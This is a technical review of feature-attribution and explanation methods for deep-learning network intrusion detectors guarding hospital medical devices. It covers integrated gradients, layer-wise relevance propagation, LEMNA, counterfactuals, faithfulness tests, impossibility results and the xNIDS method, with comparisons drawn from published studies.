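A gradient measures how much the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Gradients are quick to compute for a neural network, but they can mislead when the score has levelled off. For example, a unit might output min(1, b + n), where b is 1 for an unusually large transfer and n is 1 for a new destination. When both are 1, slightly reducing either one leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero even though these two inputs produced the output.

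Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline record x′ to the actual record x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the unit's gradient with respect to each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each input gets 0.5. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line. Software replaces the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

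*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) sets out the two principles behind integrated gradients. Under "sensitivity", an input that differs from the baseline and changes the output must get a non-zero attribution. Under "implementation invariance", two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats a claim that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy a set of principles including these two. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves uniqueness within a class of methods from different sets of principles, one of which requires, among other things, that the attributions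 add up and that an input the model ignores gets zero.

A hospital must still choose a baseline, which *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls an open research question. The paper mentions the suggestion of a black image for photographs. Flow records have no obvious equivalent, since an all-zero record would describe a connection with no packets. The method does not assume that inputs are independent, but its straight line can pass through impossible records, such as one in which a flag is half set. The method also needs the model's gradients, which a vendor may not provide.

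**Different rules can produce equal attributions.** The unit in the previous section, max(0, b + n − 1), responds only when the transfer is large and the destination is new. Its gradients are 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second, so each input again gets 0.5. Shapley values also give each input 0.5 in both units. But if the analyst learns that the destination belongs to the manufacturer and sets n to 0, the output of max(0, b + n − 1) falls to 0, while the output of min(1, b + n) stays at 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs.

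### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and works backwards. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The software repeats this until it reaches the original inputs. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel, so practical versions adjust the formula. For example, with contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same relevance of 0.8 splits into 24 and −23.2.

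The method does not create altered records, so it needs no assumption about how inputs vary together. It does need access to every weight and intermediate value in the network. *Explainable Deep Learning* lists it among the methods that do not account for implementation invariance.

It also has a hidden baseline. Lundberg and Lee describe it as equivalent to another method, DeepLIFT, with every unit's reference value set to zero. For an input, zero is the average value if engineers subtracted the average, or the smallest value in the training data if they scaled the input to run from 0 to 1. This routine scaling choice can therefore change the attributions for the same traffic.

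### LEMNA

LEMNA, a method from 2018 designed for security software, addresses two weaknesses of LIME. Like LIME, it makes altered copies of a record and needs only the detector's outputs. Instead of a single linear model it fits a mixture of several:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

Each component k has its own coefficients βₖ, error term εₖ and share πₖ, and the shares add up to 1. The explanation uses the coefficients of the component that best fits the record. On the pump server, a new destination adds 0.10 to the score when the connection rate is ordinary and 0.60 or 0.65 when it is high. A single linear model has to average these effects, but a mixture can have a component for each situation, and the one for high connection rates would give the new destination a coefficient of about 0.625.

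LEMNA also accounts for links between neighbouring inputs, using a constraint called fused lasso that limits the total absolute difference between neighbouring coefficients, Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁|. Over five successive packets, the coefficients 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0 give a total of 0.6, while 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.3 give 1.2. The constraint therefore favours explanations that pick out consecutive packets over those that pick out scattered packets.

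Fused lasso's assumption that neighboring inputs are related makes sense for bytes in a file or packets in a sequence. In a table of flow statistics, the order of the columns is arbitrary, so moving "duration" next to "byte count" could change the explanation without changing the detector. Fused lasso also doesn't account for dependencies between inputs that are far apart in the list.

| Method | Related inputs | Access needed |
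|---|---|---|
| LIME | Usually altered separately | Outputs only |
| Kernel SHAP | Usually treated as independent | Outputs only |
| Integrated gradients | No independence assumption, but the path may include impossible records | Gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | No altered records | All weights and intermediate values |
| LEMNA | Neighbouring inputs linked | Outputs only |

### One alarm or the whole detector

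All of these methods produce local explanations, which concern a single output. A global explanation describes how the detector behaves across many records. The most common one in this field ranks inputs by their average absolute SHAP value.

Ribeiro and colleagues stress that inputs can matter locally without mattering globally, and the reverse. Suppose a new destination adds 0.6 to the score of one flow out of 100 and nothing to the others. Its average contribution is 0.006, so a global ranking places it below an input that adds 0.01 to every flow. An analyst who consulted only that ranking would dismiss the input that produced the alarm. A global ranking is more useful to an engineer validating a detector, who needs to check whether it relies on inputs it should not.

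### Attention weights

Some detectors contain an attention layer, which gives each part of the input a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average of numbers computed from the parts. Researchers sometimes present the weights as an explanation because they show which parts the layer drew on most.

An input's effect on the attention layer's output depends on both its weight and the number that weight multiplies, so the weight alone is not an attribution. Suppose the pump server's software update has a weight of 0.9 that multiplies 0.1, and the new connection has a weight of 0.1 that multiplies 5. The update contributes 0.09 to the output, and the new connection contributes 0.5. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that an input lowered the score, and later layers may change the result again.

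Alqazzaz (2026), in *An explainable multi-head attention network for healthcare IoT threat detection*, built a detector that explains its decisions using its attention weights combined with gradients. Its reported accuracy was 99.47 percent on CICIDS2017 and 98.92 percent on TON_IoT, neither a dataset of medical-device traffic. Alqazzaz argues that detection and explanation are consistent because both use the same weights. Sharing the weights guarantees that the displayed weights were part of the calculation, but not that the highest ones had the most effect.

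The paper reports that its explanations matched attack signatures marked by experts 94.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for SHAP and 86.2 percent for integrated gradients. Agreement with experts is different from faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should disagree with the experts if the detector has learned a shortcut.

### The smallest change that would clear the alarm

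A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the record that would have produced a different outcome. Software searches for a record x′ that scores below the threshold and is as close as possible to the actual record x.

If the detector raises an alarm at a score of 0.5, an ordinary packet size would not have prevented the alarm, because the score would still have been 0.85. A familiar destination would have lowered the score to 0.30, and an ordinary connection rate to 0.15, so either would have prevented it. An analyst can see from these scores that the alarm depended on both the destination and the connection rate, but could not see this from the attributions of 0.492 and 0.367.

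Which inputs matter depends on the threshold. The hospital's policy allows isolation at a score of 0.95, and an ordinary packet size would have kept the score below that. Packet size could therefore determine whether the server stays connected, even though it has the smallest attribution, 0.042.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a traffic record that would clear the alarm. Which change is smallest depends on how the software compares a change in packet size with a change of address, and the altered record has to be one that could occur on a network. Traffic that no longer triggers the alarm may still be harmful, and an intruder who learns which change clears the alarm can use it to avoid detection.

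### How studies of medical devices use these methods

*XMeDNN* (Alani, Mashatan and Miri, 2023) describes a small deep network trained on WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a dataset recorded from a testbed of four patient-monitoring devices. The paper suggests that a firewall could later use the network's output to block the source of an attack. The network classified 96.88 percent of held-out records correctly and averaged 97.58 percent in cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers duplicated attack records about sevenfold before splitting the data, so copies of the same record could appear in both the training and test sets.

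SHAP ranked the data rate from the source as the most important input, with low rates pointing to an attack. Alani and colleagues found this reasonable because attackers keep their rates low to avoid detection. If high rates had pointed to an attack, flooding would have explained that just as easily. The SHAP plot also linked low source port numbers to attacks, which the researchers attributed to hand-made packets. They interpreted the plot themselves, and a plausible explanation for each input is weak evidence that the detector works for the right reasons.

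*A Data-Adaptive Explainable Intrusion Detection Framework for IoMT* (Ulutas, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset with a combination of tree ensembles instead of a deep network, and reported 97.01 percent accuracy. SHAP ranked flow duration first, with the time between packets and an input called Packet_num near the top. Of these three, only the time between packets is also among the top five in XMeDNN. The two detectors had different designs and inputs, so each ranking may be right about its own detector, but neither shows what distinguishes an attack in general.

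Ulutas and colleagues took the SHAP ranking as a sign that the detector used "packet-structure dynamics", among other things. They also found that Packet_num follows the order of the records in the dataset almost exactly. The attacks occur in 88 unbroken runs, so a record's position helps to predict whether it is an attack. When they repeated the procedure without Packet_num, accuracy fell to 94.91 percent. SHAP had correctly ranked Packet_num near the top, but the researchers had to check the data to see that it was a shortcut. They also reported 99.78 percent accuracy on CICIoMT2024, a larger medical-device dataset, when sorting traffic into six classes.

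*Explainable Feature-Group-Aware Cross-Attentive Expert Fusion for IoMT Intrusion Detection* (Khan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 99.76 percent for a deep-learning detector on that six-class task, but the detector caught only 61 percent of spoofing records, in which an attacker impersonates another device. It reached 99.92 percent on another dataset, IoMT-TrafficData. SHAP showed that the time between packets dominated its decisions on CICIoMT2024, while the destination port ranked first on IoMT-TrafficData. Khan, Li and colleagues also used LIME to examine one case in which the detector confused two attacks, R-U-Dead-Yet and Slowloris, and found that the port and the data rate were among the main reasons. That could help an engineer, who would know that both attacks send data to a web server very slowly.

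Khan and colleagues checked whether the groups of inputs with high SHAP values were also the ones their detector weighted heavily. The detector contains five small networks, each handling one group of inputs such as timing or size, and a "gate" that sets how much weight each network gets. SHAP values and gate weights matched most closely for spoofing and for attacks on MQTT, a messaging protocol, and less closely for benign traffic and for scans that look for weak points. A hospital would particularly want reliable explanations for benign traffic, because it is the source of false alarms. However, gate weights have the same limitation as attention weights, and a mismatch does not show which of the two measures is wrong.

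In *Explainable AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Environments*, Varol and Karakaya (2026) reviewed 48 journal articles published since 2024 on intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices, including medical ones. Explanation methods appeared in 44 of the articles, and 38 of those used SHAP, alone or with LIME. Only 10 of the 48 validated the explanations, even though the reviewers counted any specific check, including comparing two explanation methods or testing whether an explanation stays stable.

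## Testing whether an explanation is true of the detector

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the detector relied on, and plausible if its reader finds it convincing. Suppose every attack in the pump server detector's training data happened at night, and the score of 0.95 came mostly from the hour. An explanation that ranked the new destination first would convince the analyst, even though it would be wrong about the detector. A faithful explanation would rank the hour first. That would look absurd, but an engineer would learn more from it, because it would show that the detector had learned to use the hour as a shortcut for recognizing attacks.

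Few of the studies that Varol and Karakaya reviewed tested whether an explanation was true of the detector. This is hard to test partly because engineers cannot directly see what a deep network relied on, so they have no correct answer to compare the explanation with. They therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the inputs and observing how the detector's score changes.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

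Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, defined a test called descriptive accuracy. Software removes the k inputs that the explanation ranks highest and runs the detector again:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k top-ranked inputs set to 0)

Here f is the score for the label the detector originally chose. If the explanation picked out the inputs that mattered, f should fall quickly as k grows. The area under the curve of f against k summarizes this drop, and a smaller area is better.

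The three-input detector for the pump server shows how the test works. Its inputs are the connection rate (A), the new destination (B) and the packet size (C). Removing an input here means setting it to its value from an ordinary night.

| Ranking | Nothing removed | Top 1 removed | Top 2 removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| C, A, B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

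The test correctly identifies the better ranking, the one that starts with the connection rate. It is less reliable on real traffic because removing inputs can create impossible records, as altering them separately does in SHAP. If software sets a flow's packet count to zero but leaves its byte count at 40,000, the detector's score may fall only because the record is strange. An autoencoder's score may rise instead, because a strange record is harder to rebuild.

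The test can also reject a faithful explanation when either of two inputs is enough to produce the same output. For example, the unit min(1, b + n) from the previous section uses both inputs, but when the transfer is large and the destination is new, it still outputs 1 after software removes either one.

### Sparsity, completeness, stability and efficiency

Sparsity measures how few inputs an explanation marks as relevant. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to run from −1 to 1 and calculate the share that lies within a distance r of zero. If that share is high even for a small r, the analyst has only a few inputs to review. For one malicious Android app, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigned a relevance above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. Sparsity is not evidence that an explanation is true of the detector, because an explanation that names a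 single wrong input is also maximally sparse.

"Completeness" has three meanings in this literature. Warnecke and colleagues call a method complete if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input, instead of, say, a row of zeros. Other researchers use the word for how often the detector's label changes when they alter the top-ranked features. In mathematical work, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the detector's output and a baseline. A method can meet the first and third definitions and still give the largest attribution to the wrong feature.

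Stability is the overlap between the top inputs when the software explains the same record more than once. If two runs share six of their ten top inputs, the overlap is 0.6. High stability doesn't show that an explanation is true of the detector, because a program that always listed the inputs in alphabetical order would score 1.

Efficiency is the time it takes to produce an explanation. It determines whether an analyst gets the explanation before having to act, but has no bearing on whether the explanation is faithful. Kumar and Thing needed about 626 seconds to run Kernel SHAP on 1,000 of Kitsune's records. That is quick enough for one alarm, but they judged that running it on the whole dataset would take too long.

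### Six methods on malware and program code

Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four deep-learning programs. Two of the programs classify Android apps, one by their declared features and the other by their instructions. The third detects malicious PDF files, and the fourth detects flaws in source code. None analyzes network traffic. The figures below are averages over the four programs.

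| Method | Descriptive accuracy (area, lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

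Integrated gradients and LRP performed best, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them wherever the user has access to the network's internals. Kernel SHAP ranked last on both descriptive accuracy and stability. This is a concern for research on detectors for connected devices, where SHAP is by far the most common method, although some of those studies use faster versions that Warnecke and colleagues did not test.

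The unstable methods all work from randomly altered copies of a record. For the detector that reads Android app instructions, two runs of the same method shared at most 4 percent of their top 50 instructions. Some of the apps have around half a million instructions, but LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies. Using more copies might have made the explanations more stable, but it would have taken longer.

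These methods also failed to explain many decisions at all. They work only if the program labels some altered copies of an app differently from the original. Switching off features can make a malicious app look benign, but it rarely makes a benign app look malicious. In the dataset of declared features, only 31 percent of the benign apps had at least 5 percent of their copies labelled malicious. If network detectors behave the same way, these methods may be unable to explain why a detector labelled an intruder's traffic benign.

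Some explanations that looked absurd were informative. The program that searches source code gave weight to semicolons and brackets, and Warnecke and colleagues concluded that it had probably overfitted its training data. That conclusion is justified only if the explanation is faithful, because the semicolons could otherwise be an error of the explanation method. For the PDF detector, the researchers also checked the data. JavaScript ranked high, and it appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files and only 6 percent of the benign ones, so it is believable that the detector relied heavily on it.

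### Four network detectors

Kumar and Thing took up network traffic in 2024, with four published detectors: Kitsune, HorusEye, ENIDrift and HELAD. They used a tool called TRUSTEE, which trains a decision tree to imitate a detector across a whole dataset. They then measured how well the tree imitated it, a quantity called fidelity:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the detector's output for record i, tᵢ is the tree's output and ȳ is the detector's average output. A tree that matches the detector's output on every record scores 1, one that does no better than always predicting ȳ scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Kumar and Thing tested each detector on a recording of the Mirai botnet attacking a network of connected devices, and on CICIDS2017.

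| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned tree | CICIDS2017, full tree | CICIDS2017, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.000 | −0.956 | −0.018 |

Pruning matters because the full trees are too large to read. Kitsune's tree for the Mirai data had 133,377 nodes before pruning and 37 afterwards. Kitsune was the only detector with a short tree that imitated it well on both datasets. ENIDrift has the further problem that it turns packets into lists of learned numbers, so its tree splits on inputs such as "f44", which an analyst cannot check against anything.

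High fidelity does not establish faithfulness either. If packet count and byte count rise and fall together, a tree that uses the byte count can almost perfectly imitate a detector that uses the packet count.

Kumar and Thing also calculated what share of the inputs used in a tree's decisions were among SHAP's top inputs for the same records. The average was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. Kitsune's figure looks wrong, since the paper gives the three underlying scores as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37. The agreement that the paper reports for HorusEye covers fewer than four inputs in ten, and the tree predicted HorusEye's output worse than a constant would. This overlap therefore doesn't establish that either explanation is right.

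They could not measure SHAP's faithfulness directly. They tried three standard software packages for the purpose, and none could handle detectors of this kind.

One experiment in the paper gives a better check because it changes the traffic rather than the finished record. Kitsune's tree relied on the number and size of packets. When earlier researchers spread out the attack packets in the Mirai recording so that fewer arrived each second, Kitsune's reconstruction error dropped to the level of benign traffic, as an engineer would expect from the tree. HELAD's tree also relied on the number of packets, but its fidelity was zero, and HELAD's scores hardly changed when Kumar and Thing slowed the attack. A real attacker could send the slower traffic, so this test avoids impossible records. It takes more work than zeroing a column, and it tests only the property that the experimenter changes.

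### A 2025 comparison on network data

Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied much the same measures to network data. They trained deep neural networks on three datasets and compared integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, all of which need access to the model's internals.

Arreche and Abdallah's version of descriptive accuracy deletes the top-ranked inputs from the dataset and trains a new network on the rest. The new network never has to classify records with inputs blanked out, but it can learn to use whatever remains. On the RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 dataset, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 after they deleted the inputs that integrated gradients and LRP had ranked highest. On CICIDS2017, accuracy stayed level or rose as they deleted LRP's top inputs. They suggest that relationships among the remaining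 inputs kept accuracy from falling. If so, LRP may still have described the original network correctly.

Their completeness test raised or lowered the two inputs each method ranked highest for a record, in small steps, and counted how often the label changed. For the infiltration attacks in CICIDS2017, the label changed in 98 percent of records with DeepLIFT's top inputs, 3 percent with those of integrated gradients and none with LRP's. For normal traffic in RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, it changed in none with DeepLIFT's, 90 percent with those of integrated gradients and 96 percent with LRP's. A hospital would therefore need to repeat the test on its own detector and traffic to choose the best method. Even a faithful explanation fails the test whenever the label depends on more than two inputs. The researchers stopped at two because their software ran out of memory.

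In one case, Arreche and Abdallah knew what the correct explanation was, because they had trained networks to depend heavily on a single chosen input. All three explanation methods ranked that input first. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy, since a working detector probably relies on many inputs. Explanations can also be manipulated so that the reasons shown no longer match what the detector did. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods in live systems yet.

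### Two detectors for medical devices

In *Trustworthy Network Intrusion Detection Systems for IoMT*, a study from the University of Naples, D'Ambrosio, Nascita and colleagues (2026) compared explanations across detectors. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM on CICIoMT2024, the medical-device dataset. Each network receives the first 10 packets of a flow and classifies it as benign or as one of five kinds of attack. The input has six values per packet: its length, its direction, the time since the previous packet, its TCP flags, its TCP window size (how much data the sender is ready to receive) and its time-to-live (a counter that every router on the way lowers by one).

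The convolutional network and the LSTM performed almost identically, with F1 scores of 91.56 and 91.32 percent. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks found. Both models made the same mistakes, labelling about 31 percent of distributed denial-of-service flows as ordinary denial of service and about 23 percent of spoofing flows as benign.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues then ran SHAP on flows that both networks had classified correctly and compared each network's ten most influential inputs. About 50 to 60 percent of these inputs were the same for both networks. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten from the 60 inputs (10 packets with six values each) would share fewer than two on average. The overlap was far lower for spoofing. The researchers attribute this to the small number of spoofing examples, which may have led the networks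 to learn different cues.

The differences between the two networks' attributions match their designs. The LSTM relied most on the first packet and less on each later one. The convolutional network's attributions were scattered, with a peak at the fifth packet for benign flows and peaks at the third and ninth for denial of service. Both networks relied most on TCP flags for benign traffic. For denial of service, the convolutional network again relied mainly on the flags, while the LSTM relied most on the first packet's time-to-live.

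Since the early packets dominated overall, D’Ambrosio and colleagues cut the input from 10 packets to five and retrained both networks.

| | Convolutional, 10 packets | Convolutional, 5 packets | LSTM, 10 packets | LSTM, 5 packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 91.6% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| Training time | 5.8 hours | 5.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Adjustable numbers | 700,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
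| Calibration error | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The average wait for enough packets fell from 31 to 12.6 milliseconds. A program that blocks flows automatically could therefore act slightly sooner, though an analyst would not notice the difference.

To measure calibration error, the researchers grouped the outputs into bands by stated confidence. They took the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each band, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. The convolutional network's error rose mainly because it became underconfident between 80 and 100 percent. If a hospital isolates equipment at a score of 0.95, which is within that range, some attacks that used to cross the threshold might no longer do so, even though the F1 score hardly changed.

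SHAP was useful as a design aid, but the result does not show that its attributions were faithful. Five packets were enough for a retrained network, but the original may still have used all ten. SHAP gave the ninth packet a noticeable share of the attribution in the original convolutional network. D’Ambrosio and colleagues also did not test a different set of five packets. If the last five had worked just as well, the attributions would have had little to do with the retrained network's success.

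### Equal accuracy, different reasons

The two Naples networks may both have been explained correctly. CICIoMT2024 contains many patterns that separate attacks from benign traffic, and a network can learn any combination of them that works. SHAP may also have described one network better than the other, or divided credit differently among inputs that carry the same information. The overlap figure does not show which of these happened.

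Even a faithful attribution describes one trained model, not the attack, as with the SHAP rankings in the previous section. The LSTM recognises denial of service using time-to-live, which depends partly on how many routers a packet has crossed, so it might behave differently in a hospital with another network layout. The convolutional network might not be affected, because it uses mainly flags. Engineers can't tell this from the F1 scores, but they could find out by sending the same traffic through an extra router and comparing the scores.

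Warnecke and colleagues found a similar gap between detectors and their copies. They trained new networks to reproduce the outputs of two of their detectors, as a customer might do with a closed product to apply methods such as LRP. The copies' ten top inputs overlapped with the originals' by about 70 percent for Android apps and 55 percent for PDF files. So a hospital that explained a copy of its vendor's detector would often get reasons that the detector itself did not use. A vendor's update could also change the reasons without changing the test score, so engineers would have to repeat any validation based on explanations.

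### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same output from the same detector, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. Warnecke and colleagues show a case from the program that looks for flaws in source code. Integrated gradients highlighted a call to the function wmemset as a reason for the warning, while LIME highlighted another function and counted wmemset as evidence against the warning. Across that dataset, all six methods produced different top-ten lists.

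Bhusal and colleagues compared nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and also found wide disagreement about which inputs mattered. They warn against choosing a method by numerical measures alone, because a method can score well and still give high importance to irrelevant inputs. They also warn against relying on expert judgement alone, because it cannot establish accuracy or stability. An expert can find an explanation plausible even when it is not true of the detector.

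Explanations can disagree and all be correct, as the pump server's rankings were when the baseline changed. An engineer should therefore check that two explanations use the same baseline and explain the same output before treating them as contradictory. If they still conflict, rerunning the detector on realistic altered traffic can sometimes show which is correct. An analyst with minutes to act will rarely have time for this, so someone has to decide in advance which explanation method the analyst's screen uses.

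### What attributions cannot settle

Some questions about a detector can't be answered from its feature attributions, no matter how carefully the software computes them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves this for methods that are linear and complete, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a detector's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sum of theirs. It is complete if the attributions for an input add up to the difference between that input's score and a baseline score.

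A detector with a single input is enough to see the problem. Suppose a server normally sends nothing to a certain address and tonight has sent 5 megabytes. Two detectors score different amounts as follows:

| Megabytes sent | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Detector 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

With a baseline of 0 megabytes, any complete method must attribute 0.75 to the input for both detectors, because that is the difference between the baseline score of 0.10 and the actual score of 0.85. Yet sending slightly less data would lower the first detector's score and raise the second's. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the 0.75 whether limiting the transfer would lower the score.

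The theorem extends this to detectors with many inputs. For any attribution to one input, and any way the score could respond to small changes in that input, a rich enough class of possible models contains one with exactly that attribution and response. Someone who uses only the attribution to judge whether the score would rise or fall can therefore do no better than random guessing.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the record, as the second detector does. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes it as assuming complex functions made of many linear pieces. If a model is known to be a straight line, the attribution does give the direction. The theorem also concerns the worst case and does not establish how often real detectors bend in this way. It covers only conclusions drawn from the attribution alone, so it does not apply to an analyst who can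 rerun the detector at 4 megabytes and see the answer immediately.

*Sum-of-Parts* has its own impossibility result. Even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, separate numbers for each input cannot represent the function, but numbers for whole groups can. The pump server's alarm has a related difficulty, because the connection rate and the new destination act together. Subtracting the connection rate's Shapley value, 0.492, from the alarm's score of 0.95 suggests that an ordinary connection rate would have left a score of about 0.46, but the detector would actually have given 0.15. If the software treats the connection rate and the destination as one group, the group gets 0.85 and the packet size gets 0.05. Subtracting 0.85 suggests a score of 0.10 with both values ordinary, and the detector would actually have given 0.05. The grouped estimate is much closer,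 but someone first has to decide which inputs belong together.

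## Explanations built for network traffic and turned into blocking rules

In network traffic, protocol rules help determine which inputs belong together. Wei and colleagues used these rules in xNIDS, their 2023 method for explaining alarms from deep-learning intrusion detectors. xNIDS also turns each explanation into a firewall rule, so an alarm can lead directly to a blocked connection or a disconnected machine.

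### How xNIDS explains an alarm

xNIDS, like LIME, runs the detector on altered copies of the traffic and fits a linear surrogate model to the scores. It also alters earlier traffic and accounts for links between header fields, which LIME does not do.

The software first works out how far back to look. It reruns the detector on the current input and a limited number of earlier ones. If the score differs from the original by 0.01 or more, the software doubles the number of earlier inputs; otherwise, it halves it. Wei and colleagues allowed ten such changes, enough to search up to 1,024 inputs back.

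Suppose the pump server's score is 0.95 originally. It falls to 0.70 when the detector receives only the last 8 flows and to 0.88 with the last 16, but is 0.945 with the last 32, so those 32 flows account for nearly all of the score. The software then tries removing each host's flows in turn, then each protocol's, and discards those whose removal leaves the score within 0.01 of the original. A printer's flows would probably be discarded. The burst of traffic from the software update would stay if it was still raising the score. This search needs a stored copy of recent traffic, which Kitsune does not keep, so a hospital would have to record it separately.

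Next, the software makes altered copies of the inputs it has kept, choosing recent ones more often. The probability of choosing earlier input i is

pᵢ = D(i) / Σⱼ D(j)

where D gives less weight to older inputs. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the software would choose the latest of three earlier inputs half the time and the oldest one time in six. Wei and colleagues used a Gaussian curve for D. This suits a detector in which old traffic gradually loses its influence, but it could miss the early steps of an intruder who works slowly. An engineer who expects old and new inputs to matter equally can give them equal weights.

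The inputs then go into groups, such as the fields that have meaning only in TCP traffic. Each input can belong to only one group. Wei and colleagues used the detector's own groups where they knew them, as with Kitsune. If the groups are unknown, the software can look for inputs that vary together in a suitable dataset.

Finally, the software fits the linear model by a method called sparse group lasso, which minimises

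(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)² + (1 − α)λ Σ_q √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

In the first term, n is the number of altered copies, yᵢ is the detector's score for copy i, and gᵢ is the linear model's prediction. This term is small when the linear model closely matches the detector's scores near the alarm. The coefficients β are the attributions.

The second term penalises whole groups. Group q has p_q inputs, and ‖β_q‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The factor √p_q stops large groups from gaining an advantage from their size. All of a group's coefficients become zero, and the group disappears from the explanation, unless it improves the fit enough to outweigh its penalty. The third term penalises each coefficient separately, which removes unhelpful inputs from the remaining groups.

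Suppose two inputs have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4. If they make up one group, ‖β_q‖₂ = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and multiplying by √2 gives about 0.71. If they belong to two different groups, each with one other input whose coefficient is zero, the total is 0.3√2 + 0.4√2, or about 0.99. The sum in the third term is 0.7 either way. This steers the method toward explanations that draw on few groups.

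The setting λ controls how strong the penalties are, and α divides them between groups and single inputs. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.05, so nearly all the weight was on groups. If nobody knows how to group the inputs, each input becomes its own group, and the second and third terms have the same effect. A hospital explaining a vendor's closed detector could easily lack this knowledge, and would then lose the part of xNIDS that handles dependent fields.

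### The test on four detectors

Wei and colleagues compared xNIDS with five general explanation methods on four detectors. They tested Kitsune on its own published dataset. They tested ODDS, an LSTM that detects bots in web requests, on CIC-DoS2017, and used NSL-KDD for both RNN-IDS, a recurrent network, and AE-IDS, an autoencoder. The table gives the area under the descriptive-accuracy curve, which is smaller when the detector's output changes quickly as the top-ranked inputs are removed.

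| Method | Kitsune | ODDS | RNN-IDS | AE-IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNIDS | 0.316 | 0.325 | 0.430 | 0.331 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.690 | 0.623 |
| LEMNA | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.525 | 0.748 |
| LIME | 0.509 | 0.531 | 0.770 | 0.521 |
| LRP | 0.409 | 0.427 | 0.507 | 0.438 |
| SHAP | 0.643 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.593 |

xNIDS did best on every detector, and LRP came second each time. Integrated gradients, which had the best average in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues on malware and program code, came fourth or fifth. A method's record on malware is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on network traffic.

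xNIDS also gave the sparsest explanations. Repeated runs shared between 81 and 91 percent of their top inputs, compared with at most 64 percent for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

The search through earlier traffic seems worthwhile, because Wei and colleagues found that the current input alone contained too little information for a usable explanation in 26 to 36 percent of anomalous samples. For instance, when an attacker scans a network using several protocols, the current packet shows only one of them.

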